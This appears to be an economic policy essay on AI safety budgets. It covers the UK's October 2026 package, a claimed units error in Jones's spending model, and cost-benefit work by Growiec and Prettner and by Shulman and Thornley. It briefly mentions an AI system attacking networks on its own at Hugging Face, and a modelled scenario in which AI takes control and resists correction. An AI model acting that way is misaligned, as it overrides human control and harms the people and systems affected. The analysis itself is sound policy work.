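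### The October 2026 package

On 24 October 2026, a few days before the Budget, the British government announced the package that includes the institute's £120 million. The amounts in the table come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The last column sorts them by their main purpose.

| Item | £ million | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | Safety research |
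| AI Biosecurity Lab | 100 | Preparedness |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | 65 | Preparedness |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, to find weaknesses in important computer systems | 70 | Preparedness |
| National Cyber Shield, to defend systems with AI agents | 60 | Preparedness |
| AI Economics Institute | 23 | Economic research |
| Sovereign AI Fund, to invest in British companies | 60 | Industrial policy |
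| Research and procurement contracts for AI | 60 | Industrial policy |
| Local AI partnerships | 30 | Industrial policy |
| Chip design academy | 18 | Industrial policy |
| Prize for useful applications of AI | 15 | Industrial policy |
| Total | 621 | |

Excluding industrial policy leaves £438 million. Of this, £23 million is for studying how AI affects jobs and growth, and the remaining £415 million is for safety research and preparedness. More than two thirds of the £415 million is for preparedness.

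Some items could go in more than one category. The Biosecurity Lab will do research, but its first aims are to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cyber Shield includes £25 million to support British AI and security firms, which is partly industrial policy. Some of the £60 million for contracts will pay for work on AI security and assurance. The safety and preparedness total is between £390 million and £475 million, depending on how one counts the £25 million and the £60 million.

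The £415 million is harder to convert into a yearly figure because HM Treasury gave no period for any item in the table except the economics institute's £23 million, which covers three years. It would come to about £138 million a year over three years, or £83 million a year over five.

Press reports of the package differ. CNA rounds the £621 million total down to around £600 million and combines the two cyber programmes into one item of £130 million. Reid's article gives every sum in euros, but its conversion of 100 million to $134 million is right for pounds. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* lists £200 million for the Biosecurity Lab, but that is the value of the credits that companies have offered. It also gives £160 million for the cyber programmes, although the figures further down the article add up to £130 million.

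Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists new Budget figures of £154 million for cyber defences and £140 million for the government's Sovereign AI Unit. These are £24 million and £20 million more than the matching items in the table. A new training centre in Manchester, for which HM Treasury had given no cost, may account for part of the difference in cyber spending.

The Budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond when AI agents go rogue. This is the preparedness spending aimed most directly at loss of control. The other items mainly protect against diseases and cyberattacks, whether or not AI is involved, but they would also be useful if an AI system attacked computer networks by itself, as happened at Hugging Face.

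### Credits from the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in support, twice what the government is contributing. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical help. Both will let the lab use powerful models they do not offer to everyone.

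The offer probably costs the companies much less than £200 million. If running a model costs a company half of what it charges, £100 million in credits costs it £50 million, and less if the lab does not use them all. A credit is worth its face value to the lab only if the lab would otherwise have bought the same service at full price. The lab cannot spend credits on salaries, laboratory equipment or a competitor's model. Scientists who build their methods around one company's models may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

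The companies have little reason to prefer one result over another in most of the lab's early work, since OpenAI, for example, gains nothing if a vaccine project fails. The conflict would be more serious if the lab investigated whether a donor's model had helped somebody design a pathogen, and its remit includes biological risks that AI makes worse. The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee, but the Cabinet Office has not yet named the members or explained what would happen if a donor objected to a finding. A written right to publish without the donors' approval, subject to security checks, would help, as would a guarantee that credits continue for a fixed period whatever the lab finds. The lab already depends less on any one company because two competitors support it and Google DeepMind helps with its research.

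The AI Security Institute has a similar problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay for the Alignment Project while the institute tests their models. The same few experts also move between government and industry. Matt Clifford advised the Prime Minister on setting up the 2023 taskforce and now leads international affairs at Anthropic, and he welcomed the new lab on the company's behalf. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and is worth far more now, so he gave up a large gain by selling. If the government expects its officials to sell such stakes, it could reasonably set equally strict terms for gifts from companies.

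### How the government chose the sums

HM Treasury published no calculation for any of the amounts in the package. The only explanation for the size of the institute's budget is DSIT's note that £60 million a year would maintain current operations. That bases the budget on the institute's existing work, with no estimate of the danger or of what further work could achieve. The extra £120 million, which would triple the institute's planned spending if the government means it for a single year, has no published explanation.

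DSIT has published an estimate that each pound of public research spending produces an average of £8 in net benefits in the long run. At that rate, the institute's £120 million would return £960 million, but so would £120 million spent on any other research programme with average returns. The estimate covers all kinds of research, whereas the main benefit of safety research is preventing a disaster. Because it is an average, it also does not show whether the next pound for the institute would achieve more or less than the last one.

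A break-even calculation would have been more informative. At October's exchange rate, £415 million is about $555 million. If preventing one expected death is worth $10 million, as the US government assumes, the package would have to prevent about 56 expected deaths to break even. It could do that by lowering the probability of a disaster that would kill a million people in Britain by about 1 in 18,000. Britain's government uses a lower value for each death, so by its figure the package would have to prevent more deaths. The threshold would still be low, and the government could have used the same reasoning to defend a much larger sum. But it would also have had to estimate how much a biosecurity laboratory or another hundred testers would lower the probability, and it has published no such estimate.

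## Charles Jones's estimate of how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts with the risk and asks how much people should pay to reduce it, whereas a break-even calculation starts with a budget. He finds that in most scenarios the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP every year for about a decade, counting only people who are alive today. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion, according to an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026). That is over 120 times the roughly $2.5 billion that philanthropists and Anthropic together are putting into AI safety in 2026.

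The calculation appears to contain an error in its units. With consistent units, Jones's baseline assumptions justify no spending, though higher estimates of the risk still justify a great deal.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists infer the value of a statistical life from the small trades people make between money and safety, such as taking a riskier job for higher pay. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use about this figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

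Jones applies the same figure to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of that, or $100,000 a person. GDP per head is about $85,000, so people should be willing to give up more than a year's output to remove the risk. Spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year each, or about 6% of GDP.

This stretches the figure a long way. Somebody who would pay $100 to avoid a tiny risk might not pay $100,000 to avoid one a thousand times larger, because each further dollar is harder to give up. Jones's full model allows for that, but it values the end of humanity as the sum of all the individual lives lost, as the economist Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the paper. Many people would say extinction is worse than that, because it also rules out everyone who might have lived later. Chevalier notes that the public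 might also consider it less bad than the sum.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones argues that society already made a sacrifice of this kind during the pandemic. Covid-19 killed about 1.3 million Americans, a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%, so giving up a similar share of GDP might be reasonable.

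Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison. He concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% of GDP was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%, so by that estimate 4% was far too little. The pandemic's duration matters more than he suggests, because a single loss of 4% of GDP, spread over the ten years of his AI model, is only 0.4% a year.

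People also had a private reason to make the sacrifice. Those who stayed at home lowered their own risk most, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first, as Chevalier observes. Those who pay for AI safety get no such advantage.

### The model

Jones imagines one representative person who divides an income y between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. Time runs in periods of T years, with T set at ten. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of the first period. The person chooses x to maximise

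u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

where u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption in the first period, V is the value of life afterwards and δ(x) is the probability of extinction. The discount factor β makes future satisfaction count slightly less than present satisfaction. At the best level of x, one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. If even the first dollar of safety is worth less than that, the person should spend nothing.

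The probability of extinction depends on spending as follows:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ · exp(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. N is the number of people, each of whom spends x, and α determines how quickly spending reduces the risk. As spending grows from zero, the exponential term shrinks from 1 towards zero, and the risk falls from δ₀ towards (1 − φ)δ₀, the part that spending cannot remove.

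α has no obvious meaning, so Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate. The conversion is αN = −T · ln(1 − ξ).

| Parameter | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 50% | 0 to 99% |
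| Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk strikes, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| How fast extra consumption loses value, θ | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor for one year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Value placed on future generations | 0 | fixed |

In the baseline case, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, because half of the risk can be removed and the spending would remove half of that.

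Jones values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at the US average of $56,000 a year. He lowers this figure because he assumes the risk occurs ten years from now, when a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live would have only 30. After discounting, the remaining life is worth roughly 120 years of consumption.

The two parameters for how effective spending is, φ and ξ, are guesses. Jones's slides from July 2025 list the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. They also include a quick estimate of how much to spend, which multiplies the risk by the value of life and by the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. With a risk of 0.1% and a fall of 0.1%, Jones got spending of 1.8% of GDP. The March paper uses a risk of 1% and a fall of 0.01%, which gives the same result.

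### The results

Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he changes the assumptions one at a time, the lowest result is 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. The highest is 29.5%, if he also counts a future population as large as today's.

Because nobody knows the right parameters, he also ran 10 million simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33.1% of the runs, where the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. Raising the maximum risk from 2% to 10% increased the average to 20.7%.

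Fewer than 2% of the runs gave a spending level between zero and 1% of GDP. All the public programmes and proposals for AI safety so far, from Britain's institute to the bills in Congress, fall in that range.

### An error in the units

The baseline result is easy to check by hand. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person if GDP per person is $85,000. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. That reduction is worth about $33,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million, or about a quarter of the cost.

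The cause seems to be that Jones measures spending in ten-year units and the value of life in one-year units. He sets income in the ten-year period equal to 1, and confirms in a footnote that one year's GDP is then a tenth of that. But he enters the value of life as 180, which is in one-year units and should be 18 in ten-year units. The calculation therefore includes the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one year.

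Jones's own shortcut formula shows the problem. It starts with the most that people would pay to remove all the removable risk and subtracts 1/(ξT), an adjustment for how effective the spending is. Jones puts the first term at 60% of a year's GDP and the adjustment at 20%, and concludes that people should spend about 40% of GDP every year, though he notes that the shortcut is too rough for sums this large. But 60% of one year's GDP is only 6% of ten years' GDP. Subtracting 20% from 6% gives a negative number, so the optimal spending under the formula is zero.

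Solving the full equation gives the same answer. The solution is the 15.8% Jones reports when using the value of life as he enters it, but zero when that value is in ten-year units. It is also zero when the spending is treated as a single year's outlay with a single year's effect.

The problem remains in later material. Jones presented the same parameters and results in slides from August 2025, and the abstract of his published chapter repeats the claim about 1% of GDP. In January 2026, Gilson reported the 1% and 8% figures without correction.

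The table compares some of Jones's cases with the results in consistent units.

| Case | Jones's result, % of GDP a year | With consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0 |
| Risk of 2% instead of 1% | 23.2 | 0 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0 |
| The risk strikes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0 |
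| An equally large future population also counts | 29.5 | 4.9 |

If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, the optimal amount to spend is zero, but only narrowly. Removing all of that risk is worth about 0.61 years of GDP, so the first dollar pays for itself only if −ln(1 − ξ) × 0.61 is greater than 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. With everything else at baseline, ξ must be above about 81%. By a rough recalculation, some spending would be worthwhile in only about 15% of the simulations, compared with 67% in the original.

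### What survives

The opening argument does not depend on the model, and its units are right. At the usual value of life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. But that is the most people should pay to remove the risk completely. Setting a budget also requires an estimate of how much of the risk the money would remove.

With the units corrected and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, a higher risk also leads to large budgets. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If the risk over the coming decade is 5%, the corrected model gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's claim fails mainly because he assumed a risk of 1%, which he chose to be cautious.

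Counting future generations also raises the corrected result. Even a modest allowance, a future population as large as today's, takes it from zero to almost 5% of GDP. But Jones's most striking claim, that people who care only about themselves should spend at least 1% of GDP in most scenarios, no longer holds after the correction.

### The first few billion dollars

The corrected model is a poor guide to budgets of a few billion dollars, so it does not show that governments should spend nothing. Jones set the whole curve by guessing what spending an entire year's GDP would achieve. Because the curve is a smooth exponential, that guess also determines what the first billion achieves. In the model, the thousandth billion is only about 2% less effective than the first, and each dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety from the start.

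But each extra dollar of research funding achieves less, because the first money can go to the best projects and the most capable people, and later money has to go to weaker ones. Suppose the first $10 billion lowered the risk from 1% to 0.99%. If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, that reduction would be worth $340 billion, or 34 times the cost. The first $10 billion could have this effect even if spending a whole year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowered the risk only to 0.75%.

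The shape of the curve relating spending to risk therefore matters a great deal. Jones's quick estimate assumes that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level. If that held at every level of spending, the first dollars spent would reduce the risk far more than later ones. Correcting the estimate to ten-year units lowers it from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, which is still about $56 billion a year.

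Spending a billion dollars breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million. Nobody has measured whether safety research achieves even this small a reduction. The first billion might achieve almost nothing if the important problems need very large experiments, or if developers ignore the results. Funders can learn from a grant programme's early projects before expanding it, but a model that treats ten years of spending as a single decision doesn't allow for this.

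In August 2025 Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP. To break even, spending that much every year for ten years would have to lower the risk from 1% to about 0.97%. That may well be achievable, but on Jones's own curve the spending would achieve only about a third of that reduction, so the case for $100 billion has to come from evidence about particular measures. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, instead start from a package of measures with estimated costs.

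### A planner who would pay even more

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate what a benevolent planner would pay to make advanced AI safe. They assume that an AI able to do all economically valuable work has taken control of the world's main decisions. If its goals match human interests and people can still correct them, the economy grows very fast and humanity survives. If its goals are wrong from the start, everybody dies immediately. If its goals turn out wrong later and it resists correction, everybody dies after 50 years.

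With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of delayed extinction, the planner would give up between 12% and 98% of consumption every year, depending on the growth rate and how heavily the planner discounts the future. With growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the figure is 25%.

These numbers are much larger than Jones's opening argument would give for similar risks, and they measure something different. The planner's money removes all of the risk with certainty, so the numbers don't depend on how well research works. The payments also continue forever, while Jones's stop after a decade. A government could not use either number as a research budget.

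The value that Growiec and Prettner place on life also pushes the result up. They assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. For an immediate risk p, the share of consumption the planner would give up then works out as

1 − exp(−p(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

where C₀ is consumption at the start, g is the growth rate and ρ is the discount rate. The figures in their table imply that ln C₀ is about 10.8, which makes a year of life worth almost 11 times a year's consumption. Jones's $10 million, spread over 40 years, makes it worth 4.5 times. With his value of life and ordinary growth of 1.75%, the planner's payment falls from 25% of consumption to about 6%.

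Assuming logarithmic utility gives a conservative estimate of how much to spend. Growiec and Prettner think people are more averse to risk than this assumption implies, so that extra wealth adds less to their satisfaction. A planner with those preferences would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction, or would not build the AI at all. In Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, the planner would refuse to build it if the chance of immediate extinction were above 0.28%.

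They also say the 10% figure follows from even the lowest expert estimates, such as that of the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%. This is misleading because their illustration of LeCun's view includes a 50% chance that such an AI arrives and a 1% chance that it then takes control, but they calculate the payment as if both had already happened. That makes the risk about 200 times higher. Correcting for this reduces the planner's payment from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%. In the United States that would be roughly $27 billion a year, still far more than anybody spends on AI safety now.

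### Other criticisms

Both papers assume that an AI with the wrong goals would do great harm. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) examines the incentives such an AI would have to help or harm people, and objects that Jones leaves them out. If the AI would often be better off leaving people alone, the risk of great harm is lower than the chance of getting its goals wrong. In Jones's model, this would mean a smaller δ₀, and the corrected results show how quickly spending can fall to zero as the risk shrinks.

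Growiec and Prettner object that Jones treats the danger as a single event, after which people are safe. If an AI can turn dangerous decades later, ten years of spending may not be enough. They admit that their own model uses a single number for both how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to shift consumption between years, although nobody knows whether the two are linked for humanity as a whole. They also admit that the probabilities in their scenarios are rough guesses.

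The planner's payment also depends on the discount rate. With 30% growth and a 1% chance of each kind of extinction, raising the rate from 1% to 5% cuts the payment from 52% of consumption to 18%. In this kind of model, expecting humanity to end for some other reason works like a higher discount rate, because it gives people less reason to invest in the distant future. A follow-up, *The Paradox of Doom*, argues that acknowledging the risk of extinction reduces the incentive to prevent it.

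Neither calculation covers who would collect the money. Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips could pay for safety research, but his model has one person and no government. Chevalier thinks the natural extension is for each country to spend in proportion to its GDP, but she doubts that countries would. Some could free-ride on American research. If the United States slowed its AI development, poorer countries might speed theirs up, because they have more to gain from quick growth.

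She tests this against asteroid defence, which also protects the whole planet. By her rough estimate, US spending on it implies a value of about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses after allowing for the ten-year wait. This is evidence of what governments are willing to pay, which may be too little. Even at the lower value, spending $1 billion on AI safety would break even if it reduced the chance of extinction by about 1 in 255,000.

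## Shulman and Thornley's costed package

Shulman and Thornley list measures the US government could fund against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, add up the costs and estimate how far the whole package would lower the risk. Then they apply the cost-benefit test that federal agencies already use for rules on road safety and pollution. They conclude that a ten-year package costing less than $400 billion, with very little of it going to AI risk, passes the test even if the government counts only American lives.

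### The risk and the costs

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk stays constant. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

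| Measure | Cost over ten years, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Biodefence plans in President Biden's 2023 budget request, extended from five years to ten | 176.4 |
| A national network that checks wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | 122.4 |
| More staff for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to 10 |
| AI safety and governance | up to 10 |
| Total | 319.6 |

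Biological measures make up 94% of the total. They include better protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. The nuclear measures are cheap because many, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, require decisions rather than purchases. The AI money would pay for research on alignment and on how neural networks work internally, and for work on rules and institutions. Shulman and Thornley use a cost of $400 billion in their test, which leaves a margin of about $80 billion above the total.

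### The sum

If the package lowers the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points, it lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, because each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying if a catastrophe happened. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

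Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost on the first day and gets the whole benefit ten years later. They discount the benefit at 7% a year, the highest rate in federal guidance, which reduces it from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley chose these assumptions to be harsh. They think a fall of 0.5 points is more likely, and they prefer the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%.

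| Fall in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| 0.1 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion | 4 |
| 0.5 points | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | 20 |

A fall of 0.5 percentage points is a lot to expect, because it would remove more than a quarter of the 1.85% risk. AI accounts for over half of that risk by Ord's figures but gets 3% of the money. If the AI work achieved nothing, the other measures would have to remove about three fifths of the risk from pandemics and nuclear war. The share they would truly have to remove is somewhat lower, because Ord's 3% estimate for pandemics leaves out those that kill billions but from which humanity recovers.

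### How much risk each dollar removes

Jones is far more pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. On his baseline curve, the first $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate for the same money is 22 times as large, and their preferred estimate is 112 times as large. The comparison is rough because Jones considers only extinction caused by AI. Measured by the reduction in each American's chance of dying, the cautious estimate is about 12 times his.

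This difference determines whether the package is worth its cost. If the risk falls by 0.0045 percentage points instead of 0.1, the benefit drops from $646 billion to $29 billion, or 7 cents for each dollar spent. The higher value of life and the lower discount rate raise that only to 18 cents. If the risk falls by 0.5 points, the benefit is about $1 trillion, two and a half times the cost, even if the government values a year of healthy life at just $50,000, an old benchmark in American medicine.

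Nobody has measured how much the package would reduce risk. Shulman and Thornley put the reduction at 0.1 percentage points, but say that a full defence of this figure would not fit in the chapter. They ask readers to imagine a very large number of worlds like ours in 2025, and think the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible for a long list of concrete measures, and more plausible than Jones's figure. But they give one figure for the whole list, so a government that wants to fund only some of the measures cannot tell how much those would reduce risk.

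Shulman and Thornley have a better argument for the pandemic measures, which doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so the chance in any year is about 1%. Preventing one in five would lower that chance to 0.8% and be worth $32 billion a year, enough to cover the measures' cost of about $30 billion. No similar argument supports the AI spending, because there has been no AI disaster on that scale from which to estimate a frequency.

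### The AI line in 2026

Shulman and Thornley do not list the projects that their $10 billion for AI would pay for. The sum was large compared with their estimate of existing spending, which was less than $100 million a year. But philanthropists and Anthropic alone would spend $10 billion in four years at their 2026 rate of roughly $2.5 billion a year. The figure is therefore out of date as an estimate of what the field can use. It is still an ambitious target for the US government, since $1 billion a year is 100 times CAISI's budget. Growiec and Prettner's description of safety spending as close to zero per cent of GDP also remains accurate, because $2.5 billion is less than 0.01% of American GDP.

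Shulman and Thornley tested the package at $400 billion, so its AI funding could grow from $10 billion to $90 billion without changing any of their ratios. On their harshest assumptions, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, and $90 billion breaks even at about 1 in 7,200. The timing of the risk also favours a larger sum. Ord's 10% rests on a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120, and Shulman and Thornley spread the danger evenly over the century. If human-level AI arrives in the next few years, much more of the danger falls within the decade that the package covers.

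More money could also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post claiming a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, objects that the post doesn't estimate how much risk each dollar would remove. People in the field often accuse one another of making the danger worse, and the commenter fears that spending $100 billion a year might do so on balance. That is over ten times what even the $90 billion line would provide each year, but the worry also applies to smaller sums if funders cannot tell good projects from bad ones. This is a reason to increase the AI budget in steps.

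### Why the case rests on people alive today

Earlier writers also used the value of life to argue for spending on catastrophic risks. Parson's *The Big One* (2007) describes the method used by the American judge Richard Posner in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. Posner divided what the government spent on a danger by the cost of the disaster, to find how likely the disaster would have to be for that spending to be about right. He put the cost of a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, including other harm. The government was spending about $2 billion a year, which would be right if the chance of an attack were 2 in a million a year. Parson guessed that the chance was between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The method is good for exposing neglect, but as Parson notes, it can't be used to decide what a government should buy or how much. Shulman and Thornley's list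 of measures is an improvement in that respect.

Posner's result also depended heavily on the value he gave to human extinction. He valued each of 6 billion lives at $50,000 and doubled the total to allow for future generations, giving $600 trillion. Assuming a 1 in 10 million chance each year that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, he found that the collider would do $100 million more harm than good. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, raises the collider's research benefits from $250 million a year to $350 million and lowers the value of a life to $35,000, which turns the loss into a gain of about $1 billion.

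In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), Matheny counted the value of all future human lives, an approach that can justify almost any budget. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) reports a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000 and arrives at $750 trillion a year for asteroid defence, over nine times the world economy. Matheny also gave a figure of $16 billion to $32 billion a year, which assumes that humanity would die out within a generation anyway.

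Shulman and Thornley object to counting future lives in a project's cost-effectiveness and then comparing the result with the thresholds governments use for ordinary life-saving. A government that funded every project this method justified would spend more than most of its citizens would accept. It might pay researchers to abandon risky fields, build isolated underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to pay for it all. Many people also reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument from present lives avoids both problems. About 80% of the years of life the package saves would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion, or 1.3 times the cost.

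They also argue that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one devoted to the far future. The best measures against extinction, including AI safety, already pass the ordinary test, and the remaining ones add little. Refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation are an exception, because they would save few people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to give for later generations. At $5 per American, that comes to $1.65 billion a year. The claim that the two policies would differ little also depends on a judgement about effectiveness, that further spending soon achieves much less. If AI safety needed very expensive experiments before it produced anything useful, the two policies could have quite different results.

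### Doubts about the ratio and the risk

A finance ministry might reject a project that returns $1.60 for each dollar, because it has many others to choose from. Britain's estimate of the average return on public research, for example, is several times higher. The package would also no longer break even if its costs overran by two thirds. Shulman and Thornley wanted to show that it passes a cost-benefit test on harsh assumptions, but a minister comparing it with other programmes needs a best estimate. Their best estimate is a return of $20 for each dollar, which depends on the fall of 0.5 points.

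The ratio would also improve if other countries shared the cost, since most of the lives saved would be outside the United States. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could split the cost so that each gained more than it paid.

Forecasters disagree widely about the risk. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, more than 200 people spent four months making forecasts. Some were experts on the dangers, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

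| Forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The informal analysis *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' numbers, valuing a life at $7 million and using a 3% discount rate. A 1% relative reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million a year. The same reduction in all catastrophic risk would be worth $44 billion. With the experts' forecast of 5%, the AI figure rises to about $58 billion.

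The $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it removed 1.2% of the AI risk by the superforecasters' estimate, or 0.2% by the experts'. To break even, the whole $400 billion package would have to remove about 9% of all catastrophic risk by 2050. The thresholds are probably lower, because the analysis assumes that a catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity. So even fairly sceptical forecasts can justify a substantial AI budget, provided the work reduces the risk somewhat.

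The disagreement matters more for deciding how soon to spend. For 2030 the two groups differ by a factor of 35, and a government that believed the superforecasters would see little reason to hurry. But these forecasts are four years old, and forecasters had already underestimated AI by then. Shulman and Thornley point out that results on two of four tests of AI ability in June 2022 fell outside the 90% confidence ranges forecasters had given ten months earlier.

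### Paying by the unit of risk

A funder could also set a price for reducing risk and use it to choose between projects. Linch's *.01% Fund* (2022) proposes a fund for projects that, if all went well, would lower existential risk by at least 0.01 percentage points. Each 0.01 points would cost $100 million to $1 billion, including the value of people's time. The fund would make first grants of $30,000 to $10 million, and successful projects would then go to larger funders. The table compares this price with the other estimates, though each is for a slightly different kind of disaster.

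| Estimate | Cost of lowering the risk by 0.01 points |
|---|---|
| Linch's target | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, preferred estimate | $8 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, cautious estimate | $40 billion |
| Jones's baseline, first $400 billion | about $900 billion |

On Shulman and Thornley's harshest assumptions, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth about $65 billion to the United States. A public fund could take that as its upper limit, start with the cheapest projects and continue until its money ran out. But Linch's price is a target, and projects that good may not exist. When a reader asked about the effect of some existing projects, Linch had no model for any of them. Linch later called the prices off-the-cuff and thought they were more likely too low than too high. Linch's proposed fund had not launched six months after the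 proposal, and Linch had no plans to start it. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses a figure equivalent to about $460 million per 0.01 points, but that is also a threshold, not a measured result.

Linch would also have left most AI safety work to other funders, because it is harder to tell which AI projects reduce the risk. A public fund for AI would face the same difficulty. Applicants would have an incentive to exaggerate, and a funder that picks the highest claims tends to pick the most overestimated ones. Linch concedes that the fund might end up with projects that together claimed to save the Earth ten times over. One safeguard is to cap the total reduction claimed for each danger at an independent estimate of that danger. The funder must also allow for overlap between projects. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, either of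 two pandemic measures alone would lower a 1% risk to 0.5%, but once the first is in place, the second removes only another 0.25 percentage points.

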